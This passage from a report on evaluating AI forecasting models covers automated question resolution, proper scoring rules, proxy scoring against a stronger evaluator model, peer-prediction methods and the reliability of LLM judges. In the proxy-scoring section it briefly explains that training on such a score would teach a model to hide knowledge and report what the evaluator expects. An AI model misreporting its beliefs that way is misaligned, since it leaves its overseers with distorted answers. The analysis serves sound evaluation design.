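Questions about the future avoid most of these leaks, but the foundation would need a lot of them. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* puts the number needed to tell a good forecaster from a great one at more than 1,000 hard questions. In Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, the company describes a system that wrote and resolved 1,499 of them:

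1. The system started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. An AI agent with web search drafted up to seven rough questions from each.
2. Another agent added exact conditions for a yes or no, which produced 14,073 questions.
3. Further agents rated each question's quality, its clarity and whether an AI could resolve it. Only questions with the top rating on all three went through, and the system then removed duplicates.
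4. Models made their forecasts using research from October 2025.
5. In January 2026, three copies of Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome. If they disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion.

To measure the errors, an expert carefully resolved a random sample of 100 questions. Three had no valid resolution, and the system had detected only one of these. It had also given two wrong answers, for four errors in all. The researchers estimate that 3.9 percent of the questions were unusable (with a plausible range of 1.1 to 8.4 percent) and that the system resolved 4.9 percent wrongly (1.6 to 9.8 percent). Metaculus, where people write the questions, cancels about 8 percent. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the generated questions. They accepted 112, found 25 trivial or uninteresting and rejected 12 as ambiguous or flawed.

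These error rates are low enough for the foundation to generate its 400 open questions this way, as long as it checks a sample by hand for wrong resolutions, which distort the scores. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking 100 would take about 22 hours. Questions about whether an obscure event happened most need checking, because an agent may take a lack of search results as proof that it didn't. The foundation should not use the evaluator or the candidate to resolve questions. In the FutureSearch test, Gemini 3 Pro resolved most of the questions and was also the best forecaster, so a fact that it misread in both roles could have improved its score.

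The mix of topics needs checking too. Of the 1,499 questions, 121 were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza. The researchers had an AI compare random pairs of questions within each topic, and it rated 70 percent of them completely different. But the answers to two questions on different subjects can still depend on the same ceasefire.

### Simulated worlds

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid waiting for outcomes by asking about simulated worlds. They pause a simulation, give the models a written report on its state and ask what will happen next. They then replay the simulation from that point, usually 1,000 times with different random events. If something happens in 700 of the 1,000 replays, its chance is about 70 percent. They can therefore detect a 10-point error in a model's forecast from a single question, which would take hundreds of real events.

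Researchers can also use replays to test forecasts of rare events. In a city-building game, the researchers asked 24 models about 940 events with an average chance of 1.5 percent. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent. An epidemic simulator let them test "what if" questions by running the same outbreak with and without a vaccination campaign. The foundation faces a similar problem when it predicts what a grant will change.

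The drawback is that skill in a simulated world may not carry over to the real one. The simulations are simpler than reality, and the models have probably read about them in training. The models also see only a report, so even a perfect forecaster might not match the true probabilities. The models' ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking on Metaculus, but only 0.37 with their ranking on ForecastBench.

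Models did set their upper estimates too low in both settings. The outcome should have exceeded these estimates at most 25 percent of the time, but it exceeded them 56 percent of the time in the strategy game *Freeciv* and 82 percent of the time for historical measles cases. For the foundation, simulated questions are most useful as an extra, separately scored test of conditional forecasts and forecasts of rare events.

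### Making a subjective question answerable

"How much value has this organisation created?" leaves so much open that two models could agree on every fact and still give very different answers. One might count lives saved and the other money raised. Before asking, the foundation should fix what the terms mean, what information the models may use, the unit of the answer and how a judge will assess it. For two malaria charities, the question could become:

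> Using only the attached documents, estimate how many times as much value charity A created as charity B between 2021 and 2025. "Value" means years of healthy life that people would not have had without the charity. Five health economists will each spend 20 hours on the same documents and give their own ratio. We will compare your answer with their median.

The new version asks for a ratio because some judges give consistently higher estimates than others. Suppose a generous judge puts A at 6,000 years of healthy life and B at 2,000, while a strict judge puts them at 3,000 and 1,000. The generous judge's estimates are twice as high, but both judges think A created three times as much value as B. If a judge multiplies every estimate by the same factor *g*, it cancels out of the ratio *g*A/*g*B. The candidate can then concentrate on comparing the charities without having to guess how generous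 the judges will be.

A ratio doesn't remove every kind of bias. If a judge adds 1,000 years to both of the strict estimates, the ratio falls from 3 to 2. A judge who favours one charity's methods will also distort the comparison. The ratio becomes unstable if B created almost no value, so B should be a well-documented charity with a clear positive effect. Ratios also allow a consistency check. If a model's ratio is 3 for A to B and 2 for B to C, its ratio for A to C should be 6.

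There is a little evidence that people can make such comparisons. In *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work*, Sempere (2020) went through forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen's online research posts and found it doable to judge the projects' relative value. But this was one person's assessment of one researcher's work, so it doesn't show that different judges would agree.

A sceptic might say that "value" is only a label for a collection of specific measures, such as malaria cases or money raised, and that the foundation should drop the word and ask about those measures directly. Vague terms also let people with a stake in the answer choose whichever meaning suits them.

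The reply is that groups with different priorities may never agree on an exact definition, and people can make useful judgements without one. Film reviews help people choose what to watch even though nobody has defined a good film. The foundation can appoint a panel and ask the models to predict its verdict. Specific measures can also be too coarse for the decision. Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe is about 10 percent and a grant would lower it by one in a million. Subtracting the forecast with the grant from the one without it would be useless, because the error in either would be far larger than the difference.

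The sceptic is right when a specific measure captures most of what the foundation cares about, as healthy life years probably do for the malaria charities. No single measure comes close to doing that for a charity that funds basic research, so there the foundation is better off asking for the panel's judgement.

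## Scoring probabilities against outcomes and against the evaluator's forecasts

Once both models have answered, the foundation has to turn their probabilities into scores. The simplest method is to count how often a model gave the higher probability to the outcome that happened. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that this hit rate suits tasks with a fixed answer, such as spotting a cat in a photo, but not partly random events. Forecasts of 51 percent and 99 percent get the same score if the event happens.

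Another simple method is to measure how far each probability is from the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 70 percent is off by 0.42 on average, while a forecast of 100 percent is off by 0.30. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives this method as an example of an improper score.

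A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its real belief. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), such rules began in meteorology, as a way to grade weather forecasts. The Brier score and the log score are both proper. If a model gives an event the probability *p*, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then:

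- Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²
- log score = ln *p* if the event happens, and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

A lower Brier score is better, and so is a log score closer to zero. The proof that the Brier score is proper takes two lines. If the true chance is *t*, the expected score is

*t*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *t*)*p*²
= (*p* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*).

The model cannot change the last term, so it does best by reporting *p* = *t*, which makes the first term zero. The last term depends only on the events, so the foundation should compare models only on the same questions.

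### Confident mistakes and rare events

The two scores differ most when a model is confident and wrong:

| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | minus infinity |

If a model gives an event a 99.9 percent chance instead of 90 percent and the event doesn't happen, its Brier penalty is less than a quarter larger, but its log penalty is three times as large. One mistake at 100 percent makes the model's average log penalty infinite, however well it did on the other questions. The foundation can prevent this by counting any answer above 99.9 percent as 99.9, and any answer below 0.1 percent as 0.1.

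The log score is also much more sensitive than the Brier score to errors about rare events. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance and a model says 0.01 percent. On average, the Brier score penalizes this error about a hundredth as much as saying 60 percent for an event with a 50 percent chance. The log score penalizes it nearly twice as much as the 60 percent forecast. A foundation that worries about rare disasters should therefore look at the log score.

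Two proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an event has a 70 percent chance, one forecaster says 79 percent and another says 60. The first has the better expected Brier score because 79 is closer to 70. The second has the slightly better expected log score, −0.6325 against −0.6332. The foundation therefore has to choose between the two scores before the candidate answers anything.

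### Wrongly recorded outcomes

A proper score gives the right incentive only if the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose the system that looks up outcomes gets 5 percent of them wrong, in both directions. For an event with a 2 percent chance, the probability that the system records a "yes" is

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068.

The candidate now gets its best expected score by reporting 6.8 percent, more than three times the true chance. Almost three quarters of the recorded "yes" outcomes for such events would be mistakes. The distortion is much smaller for likelier events. A 30 percent chance would appear to be 32 percent, and a 50 percent chance would be unaffected. On a set of rare disasters, though, a vague model that never reports less than 7 percent could outscore a model that gets every probability right.

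If the foundation knows the error rates, it can correct the scores with a formula from Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*. Let *a* be the share of events that happened but that the system recorded as "no", and *c* the share that did not happen but that it recorded as "yes". Let *S*₁ be the score the forecast would earn if the event happened, and *S*₀ the score if it didn't. The corrected score is

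- [(1 − *c*)*S*₁ − *aS*₀] / (1 − *a* − *c*) after a recorded "yes"
- [(1 − *a*)*S*₀ − *cS*₁] / (1 − *a* − *c*) after a recorded "no"

With both error rates at 5 percent, a forecast of 2 percent gets a corrected Brier score of 1.014 after a "yes" and −0.053 after a "no". Both scores fall outside the usual range of 0 to 1, but for an event with a 2 percent chance they average 0.0196, the same as the forecast would average with correct outcomes.

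The correction multiplies the variance of the scores by 1/(1 − *a* − *c*)², which is 1.23 here, so the foundation needs about 23 percent more questions for the same precision. If both error rates were 30 percent, it would need more than six times as many. The foundation also has to estimate *a* and *c* separately, using a sample checked by hand. If the system often misses events that happened but rarely records ones that didn't, *a* will be much larger than *c*, and a single overall error rate would give the wrong correction.

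### The proxy score

For the 400 open questions, the foundation has the evaluator's forecasts but no outcomes yet. The obvious proxy score is the squared difference between the candidate's probability and the evaluator's.

Suppose the evaluator's forecast is *r* = *t* + *b* + *e*. Here *t* is the true chance, *b* is the evaluator's systematic error, or lean, and *e* is random error that averages zero and is independent of the candidate's report *p*. Squaring the distance gives

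(*p* − *r*)² = (*p* − *t* − *b*)² − 2(*p* − *t* − *b*)*e* + *e*².

The middle term averages zero, so the expected proxy score is

(*p* − *t* − *b*)² + the variance of *e*.

The variance is the same for every candidate, and the rest is smallest when *p* = *t* + *b*. The candidate therefore does best by predicting the evaluator's average forecast, which equals the true chance of the event only if the lean *b* is zero. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, in general, the squared distance to a proxy forecast is strictly proper if and only if the proxy equals the true chance on average.

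Suppose every event in a set has a true chance of 30 percent. Candidate A always says 30 percent and candidate B always says 40. If the foundation scores them against outcomes, B's Brier score minus A's is

(0.4 − *y*)² − (0.3 − *y*)² = 0.07 − 0.2*y*.

A's lead averages 0.01 per question, but A leads by 0.07 when an event doesn't happen and trails by 0.13 when it does, so the standard deviation is about 0.092. A's average lead reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after (2 × 0.092/0.01)², or about 336, independent questions.

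When we score against the evaluator's forecast *r*, the difference is 0.07 − 0.2*r*. If the evaluator is unbiased and its random error has a standard deviation of 0.05, A's lead still averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01. A's expected lead therefore reaches two standard errors after four questions. The outcome is in effect also an unbiased estimate of the true probability, but its random error is much larger because it can only be 0 or 1.

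Now suppose the evaluator's forecasts are too high by 0.08 on average, so their mean is 0.38. The difference then averages 0.07 − 0.2 × 0.38, or −0.006, and B wins. After four questions B leads by 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be luck. B leads by 6 standard errors after 100 questions and by 12 after 400, so adding questions makes the wrong answer look certain.

B wins whenever the lean exceeds 0.05, half the gap between the two candidates. If the candidates were only 2 points apart, a lean of just over 1 point could reverse them. With the same random error, detecting a lean of 0.05 at two standard errors takes about 340 resolved questions, slightly more than the foundation would need to compare A and B directly. The proxy score therefore saves little if the foundation wants to compare two candidates once. It saves more if the foundation checks the evaluator once and then uses it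 on many candidates, or on questions that will take years to resolve.

A lean does less harm when the candidates' own errors scatter in both directions. Suppose a third candidate says 40 percent on half of the questions and 20 percent on the others. An upward lean improves its score on the first half and worsens it on the second, and A beats it whatever the lean is. More generally, the average proxy score is

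average of (*p* − *t*)² − 2 × average of (*p* − *t*)(*r* − *t*) + average of (*r* − *t*)².

The first term is the candidate's real inaccuracy, and the last is the same for every candidate. The middle term improves (lowers) the score of a candidate that errs in the same direction as the evaluator on the same questions. An evaluator with no overall lean can still favour such a candidate, for instance if both overestimate new technologies and underestimate political delays.

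Proxy scores and Brier scores also need separate totals because proxy scores are usually smaller. A forecaster who correctly gives events a 30 percent chance averages a Brier score of 0.21 against outcomes, but a proxy score of only 0.0025 against the unbiased evaluator in the example. If the scores were combined, a model with more questions in the proxy group would appear better for that reason alone.

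### When the candidate knows more than the evaluator

The derivation assumes that the evaluator's errors are unrelated to the candidate's report. This assumption fails when the candidate has information that the evaluator lacks.

Suppose half of a set of clinics will close. One candidate has read local news reports and can tell that some clinics have a 90 percent chance of closing and the others only a 10 percent chance. The evaluator and a second candidate have not read the reports, and both say 50 percent for every clinic.

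| | Well-informed candidate | Uninformed candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score against outcomes | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Proxy score against the evaluator | 0.16 | 0 |

The uninformed candidate gets a perfect proxy score and ranks first. Yet the evaluator is perfectly calibrated, because half of the clinics it puts at 50 percent do close. Good calibration on the anchor questions is therefore not enough. To meet the condition in Witkowski and colleagues' proof, the evaluator's forecasts would have to average 90 percent for the clinics that have a 90 percent chance of closing.

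People who know that their reward depends on matching others have a reason to hide knowledge the others probably lack. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a game that pays two players for labelling a picture identically. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by typing "lynx", because the other player probably can't tell the species. The foundation's candidate has no such reason if nobody tells it how the scoring works. But it will still lose points for its honest answer, so a developer that trains it on the proxy score will teach it to hide such knowledge.

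*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) shows that the distortion shrinks as the evaluator gets more independent evidence. Suppose a clinic has a 50 percent chance of closing, and each clue about whether it will close points the right way 80 percent of the time. The candidate has one clue that points to closure, so it believes the chance is 80 percent. If the evaluator has one different clue, the candidate should expect it to forecast 61 percent on average, so reporting 61 percent gives the candidate the best expected score. If the evaluator has five clues of its own, the best report rises to 74 percent. By the paper's formula, 21 clues are enough to guarantee that the best report is within one percentage point of 80.

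The evaluator needs far less if it also has the candidate's clue. The candidate should then expect the evaluator's forecast to equal its own belief on average, because the upward and downward changes that further evidence could cause cancel out when weighted by their likelihood. The foundation can come close to this by giving both models the same documents, or by passing the candidate's sources to the evaluator before it forecasts. It should not pass on the candidate's probability, because the candidate could then gain by exaggerating that probability to influence the evaluator's forecast.

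### Four ways to score without outcomes

*Proxy scoring* originally used a crowd as the reference. Witkowski and colleagues tested it on data from 426 people and 98 questions in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that supplied forecasts of world politics to US intelligence agencies. For each question, they averaged the forecasts and then moved the average away from 50 percent, so that 70 percent became 84, because people often hold different evidence. In one of their examples, two people each see a separate flip of a biased coin and both put the chance of heads on the next flip at 68 percent, but someone who had seen both flips would put it at 76.

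They then tested how well each method could identify the better forecaster in 210 pairs of people who had answered at least 60 questions in common. With 30 questions, scores against outcomes picked the better forecaster an estimated 82 percent of the time, and proxy scores 73 percent. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores were slightly ahead, as expected of a method with less random error and some bias. Proxy scores did better at the narrower task of predicting who would do best on one particular set of 30 open questions, where they were as informative as outcomes from 30 other questions.

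That result is relevant to the foundation's 400 open questions, but it came from people, and the crowd included the forecasters being tested. A single evaluator might be more biased than a crowd, but it might also be much better informed.

*Surrogate scoring*, the method of Liu and colleagues, corrects for bias in its reference. It treats another forecaster's answer as an unreliable record of the outcome. If that forecaster says 80 percent, the method draws a "yes" with 80 percent probability, then applies the correction for wrongly recorded outcomes, using error rates estimated from the pattern of answers across many questions. If the method's assumptions hold, each forecast gets on average the score it would have got from the real outcome, so a candidate with extra information receives full credit for it.

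The method needs at least three forecasters per question and four assumptions:

- The questions are independent of one another and similar in advance.
- Once the outcome is fixed, one forecaster's information tells nothing more about another's.
- The people running the evaluation know whether more or fewer than half of the events will happen.
- Each forecaster follows the same reporting strategy on every question.

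Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts and found that it tracked true accuracy better than other methods that don't use outcomes. AI models will often break the second assumption because they share so many wrong answers. If the candidate and the evaluator both rely on the same misleading article, their agreement will look like accuracy even after the correction.

The foundation could skip the hardest step because it can measure the error rates directly on its anchor questions. Suppose the evaluator gives an average of 60 percent to anchor events that happened and 20 percent to those that didn't. Outcomes drawn from its forecasts would be wrong 40 percent of the time in the first group and 20 percent in the second. The correction would multiply the variance of the scores by 1/(1 − 0.4 − 0.2)², or 6.25, removing much of the proxy score's speed advantage. If an evaluator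 gives every event 50 percent, its error rates add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero, which is appropriate because those forecasts contain no information about the outcomes.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and rewarding each person for how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. The paper's experiment was closer to the foundation's design, in which ordinary people try to match stronger forecasters. It recruited 1,284 people online to forecast ten things, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for a prize based on outcomes, another competed for a prize based on closeness to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and a control group was entered in a random prize draw.

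| Group | Median error against outcomes (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random prize | −0.34 |
| Prize for closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Prize for closeness to outcomes | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

The errors are on a standardised scale where zero is the control group's mean. The difference between the two accuracy prizes could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of values that people thought possible, the outcome group did somewhat better. The experiment shows that people who try to match strong forecasters are about as accurate as people who try to predict the outcome. It doesn't show that scoring those people by their closeness to the superforecasters would have ranked them correctly, which is what the foundation needs.

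Reciprocal scoring assumes that forecasters expect the others to be unbiased, to work hard and to have access to the same information. Otherwise, everyone could submit zero and collect the prize for agreeing. An evaluator that forecasts honestly, whatever the candidate does, prevents this. But a single evaluator is more likely than a team to miss relevant information. Karger and colleagues imagine an untranslated article that each forecaster has a 10 percent chance of finding. If its members searched independently, a team of 50 would miss the article only 0.5 percent of the time. One evaluator would miss it 90 percent of the time, and 50 copies of the same model might all run the same searches.

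*Self-resolving prediction markets* have forecasters answer in sequence, each seeing the earlier forecasts. After every forecast the market closes with a fixed probability, and the final forecast takes the place of the outcome. Each earlier forecaster earns

*r* ln(*q*/*q*′) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*′)],

where *q* is its own forecast, *q*′ the one before it and *r* the final one. A forecaster that moves the market from 50 to 70 percent earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80 percent, and loses 0.26 if the final forecast is 30 percent. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because too little new evidence would arrive after them to keep them honest.

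Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, as in peer prediction, no forecaster gains by lying if the rest are honest. The proof assumes that all forecasters share a prior, reason perfectly and know this about each other. Each forecaster must also have some evidence of its own, and these pieces of evidence must be independent given the outcome. The final forecaster has an advantage because it has seen all the earlier reports. An evaluator that answers separately from the candidate lacks this advantage, so the foundation cannot rely on the proof just because its evaluator is the stronger model.

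Little evidence shows that any of these methods works in practice. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways to reward honest answers without outcomes, including peer prediction, and concluded that organisations should not adopt them yet. One problem is that most are too complicated for people to understand, so the incentives have no effect. Simple proxy scoring did comparatively well. In one experiment he cites, it improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. He also recommends using outcomes wherever they exist. Even a small chance of a later check against the outcome makes honesty the best strategy, as long as the forecaster's reward depends only on that check.

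### Five proper scores used in training

Every proper score rewards honesty, but the choice between them could still affect what a model learns. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by training five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each with a different proper score as its reward. They used 7,076 yes/no questions built from news stories for training and another 965 for testing. Each copy made eight forecasts per training question, and training made the forecasts that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

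Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to what happened by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). The last two came from a family called beta scores. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50 percent. On the test questions, the models scored as follows:

| Score used in training | Brier (lower is better) | Log (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
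|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

A perfectly calibrated model would have a calibration error of zero. The discrimination figure is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so random guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, a model that gave every event a probability of 28.5 percent, the share of events that happened, would have a Brier score of 0.204.

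Training helped whichever score the researchers used, and the differences between the best models were too small to rank them. When the researchers repeated the training three times each with the log score and the Brier score, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and discrimination was equal.

The models differed more clearly in the kind of error they made. The researchers used a statistical model to split each improvement into three parts. *Bias* means that the probabilities are too high or too low overall, *noise* is scatter unrelated to what happens, and *information* is how well the forecasts follow what happens. The figures are percentages of the untrained model's Brier score, and a negative figure means that the model got worse:

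| Score used in training | Gain from less bias | Gain from less noise | Gain from more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 2.60 | 1.29 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 0.44 | 3.70 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | −0.38 | 2.16 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 0.36 | 1.90 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | −1.57 | 3.68 |

The log-trained and Brier-trained models each improved by about 10 percent in total. The log-trained model gained more from lower noise, and the Brier-trained model gained more from information. This difference held in the repeated runs. The study covers one model and one set of news questions, and the five versions also wrote answers of very different lengths, so it can't show that the log score always reduces noise.

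Splitting error into bias, noise and lack of information helps in choosing an evaluator as well as in understanding a candidate. Noise in an evaluator's forecasts does the least harm, because it averages out over many questions. Bias can put candidate B ahead of candidate A, and a lack of information can put an ignorant candidate ahead of a knowledgeable one. Two evaluators with the same Brier score on the anchor questions could therefore differ a lot in how well they rank candidates.

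A developer can also undo a proper score by accident. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a common training step that divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. For a yes/no event, a model whose forecasts vary slightly around 70 percent has a wider spread of Brier scores when the event doesn't happen than when it does, so dividing by the spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. By the paper's formula, if the true chance is 70 percent, training pushes such a model towards about 84 percent. In the experiments, this step made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so measuring only the hit rate would not have revealed the problem. Turtel and colleagues left the step out for the same reason.

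Ye and colleagues also divide a forecaster's shortfall into an *information gap*, caused by evidence it failed to find, and a *reporting gap*, caused by misjudging the evidence it had. The foundation can estimate both by having the candidate answer some resolved questions twice, first with its own search results and then, in a fresh session, with the evaluator's. If the candidate's Brier score improves to the evaluator's level, it mainly needs a better search tool. If the score barely changes, the weakness is in the candidate's judgement.

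## Judging answers to subjective questions

No event will settle the 300 subjective questions, so the foundation has to decide what counts as a good answer before the evaluator judges any. The evaluator could judge an answer by how well it is reasoned, or by how close it comes to what informed people would say or to what the evaluator itself would conclude after much more thought.

The choice of reference answer can change which candidate wins. Suppose three candidates estimate how many times as much value malaria charity A created as charity B. The expert panel's median and the evaluator's quick estimate are both 3. After a long study of the documents, the evaluator finds that charity A counted some bed nets twice and lowers its estimate to 2.

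| Candidate | Answer | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | Estimates how many nets people used and how many deaths they prevented, and subtracts nets the government would have bought anyway |
| Y | 3 | Charity A spent three times as much |
| Z | 2 | Charity A counted some nets twice |

X wins on reasoning, Y on agreement with the experts and Z on agreement with the evaluator's considered view.

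Judging the reasoning needs no reference answer, but a careful argument can still miss something important, as X's did. Agreement with experts is probably closest to what the foundation wants, though it rewards Y for a poor shortcut and would penalize a candidate whose answer was better than the panel's. It is also expensive, since five economists each spending 20 hours per question would need 30,000 hours for 300 questions. The evaluator's considered view is much cheaper, but it is a proxy and reflects the evaluator's own values. The foundation should decide in advance how much reading and how many attempts count as "more thought", then use its 50 expert-answered questions to check whether the longer process gets closer to the panel than the quick one.

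### An early case

*AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split. It asked 16 models how likely it was that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI comparable to people across a wide range of tasks, would emerge by 2030. The answers ranged from 3 to 47.6 percent. Each model then rated all 16 forecasts, including its own, from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as the use of historical comparisons and the choice of statistical model. pplx-70b-online, which gave the highest probability, came first with an average rating of 4.51. The paper also scored each forecast by its closeness to the 10 percent estimate from a survey of AI researchers, and pplx-70b-online came last.

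The study could not show which ranking was better. No expert read the forecasts. The "expert scores" came from a formula, and the survey had asked a different question, about 2027. There was also no outcome to check the forecasts against. If general AI does arrive by 2030, the forecast ranked last will have been the best of the 16, but a single event would be weak evidence about which ranking was better.

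The study shows how much ratings can depend on which model is the judge. The models' average ratings ranged from 2.70 to 4.80, a gap about four times as large as the one between the best-rated and worst-rated forecasts. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, a single model's ratings scored 0.20 and the average of all 16 models' ratings scored 0.80. These models were judging their peers, so the figures could be better for a judge much stronger than the candidates.

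### Rating one answer at a time

In the simplest format, the evaluator reads a question and one answer and rates the answer, for example from 1 to 10. The foundation then averages the ratings. This takes 300 ratings per candidate, and adding a candidate later requires only another 300. Ratings can also show that every candidate is poor, which a comparison between candidates cannot.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges rated most answers generously when they saw each one in isolation, so good and bad answers often tied. When a judge rated the same answer repeatedly, at least one rating in five differed from its most common rating for that answer.

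Judges also differ in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judge models score 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. Their average scores differed by up to 219 points, but their correlations with the human scores were similar, from 0.47 to 0.56. This is because taking 200 points off every essay does not change a correlation. A team that checked only correlations would therefore miss the difference in strictness.

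Updating a model can also change how strictly it rates answers. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, and strictness shifted in all five, by up to 133 points. The foundation should use one fixed version of the evaluator for all candidates and occasionally re-rate a few old answers. In Sunkavalli's test, re-rating 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

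### Choosing between two answers

In the pairwise format, the evaluator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. It then compares them again in the opposite order, and the foundation records a tie if the verdict changes. The evaluator's general strictness no longer matters, because it applies to both answers. The evaluator can also notice differences too small to show up in ratings.

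The number of pairwise verdicts grows quickly with the number of candidates. On 300 questions, comparing two candidates takes 600 verdicts. Five candidates form ten pairs, which take 6,000 verdicts, while rating each answer separately takes 1,500 ratings.

A pairwise judge may also pick a winner when there is hardly any difference between the answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small judge models gave two sets of answers nearly equal ratings, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. When the judges had to choose between the answers, they often picked different winners from one run to the next.

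Irrelevant style can decide such close calls. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that a judge had ranked second and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. These changes reversed about 35 percent of pairwise verdicts but only 9 percent of the preferences implied by ratings. In a separate test using pairs of answers that followed the instructions equally well, ratings tied in 85 to 93 percent of pairs, while pairwise judges, which were allowed to call a tie, did so in only 2 to 7 percent. The judges were open models that are now old. Ratings may also have been steadier partly because they are less sensitive, in which case they would miss some real differences.

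### What 541,000 comparisons revealed

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on pairwise judging. It tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. The study compared the judges' verdicts with known labels, but did not test whether a stronger judge ranks weaker candidates correctly.

A judge can be repeatable and still be biased by the order of the answers, since one that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability when it judged the same pairs again, but the share of wins it gave to the first answer was 19 points away from the 50 percent expected of an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as repeatable, and its share was 12.5 points away. The share was 0.4 points away for Claude Opus 4.6 but 8.3 points away for GPT-5.4,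 so the foundation cannot assume that a strong evaluator ignores position.

Norman and colleagues also corrected the judges' agreement with people for chance. Suppose the evaluator and an expert panel each prefer candidate X on 80 percent of the questions. Even if their choices were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. If they actually agree on 84 percent, they have covered half of the distance from 68 to 100. The usual measure, *Cohen's kappa*, is therefore 0.5:

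κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On MT-Bench, a benchmark of general chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9 percent of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. The two figures were 34 to 41 points apart for every judge. Chance explains only part of this gap. If the three verdicts (first, second or tie) are equally likely, chance agreement is a third, and 84.9 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The raw percentage also leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so much of the remaining gap may come from judges picking a winner in those pairs.

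A judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which measures whether the judge picks the objectively correct answer. Some of these differences in rank are unimportant, because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were so close that a small change could move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top five on all three benchmarks.

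In the 2026 study, the difference in length between two answers had almost no correlation with the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). Work from around 2023 had attributed 20 to 40 percent of the variation in verdicts to effects such as length, but that is a different measure. The 2026 study also used a single set of pairwise instructions and switched off the reasoning of models that normally reason before they answer. Length may still matter under other conditions, so the foundation should ask all candidates for answers of similar length.

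### Checking answers against a list

A checklist replaces one broad verdict with several narrow ones. For the malaria question, the foundation could ask:

1. Does the answer estimate how many nets people used, and not just how many the charity delivered?
2. Does it subtract nets that someone else would have supplied?
3. Does it check the charity's own figures?
4. Does the final ratio follow from the reasons given?

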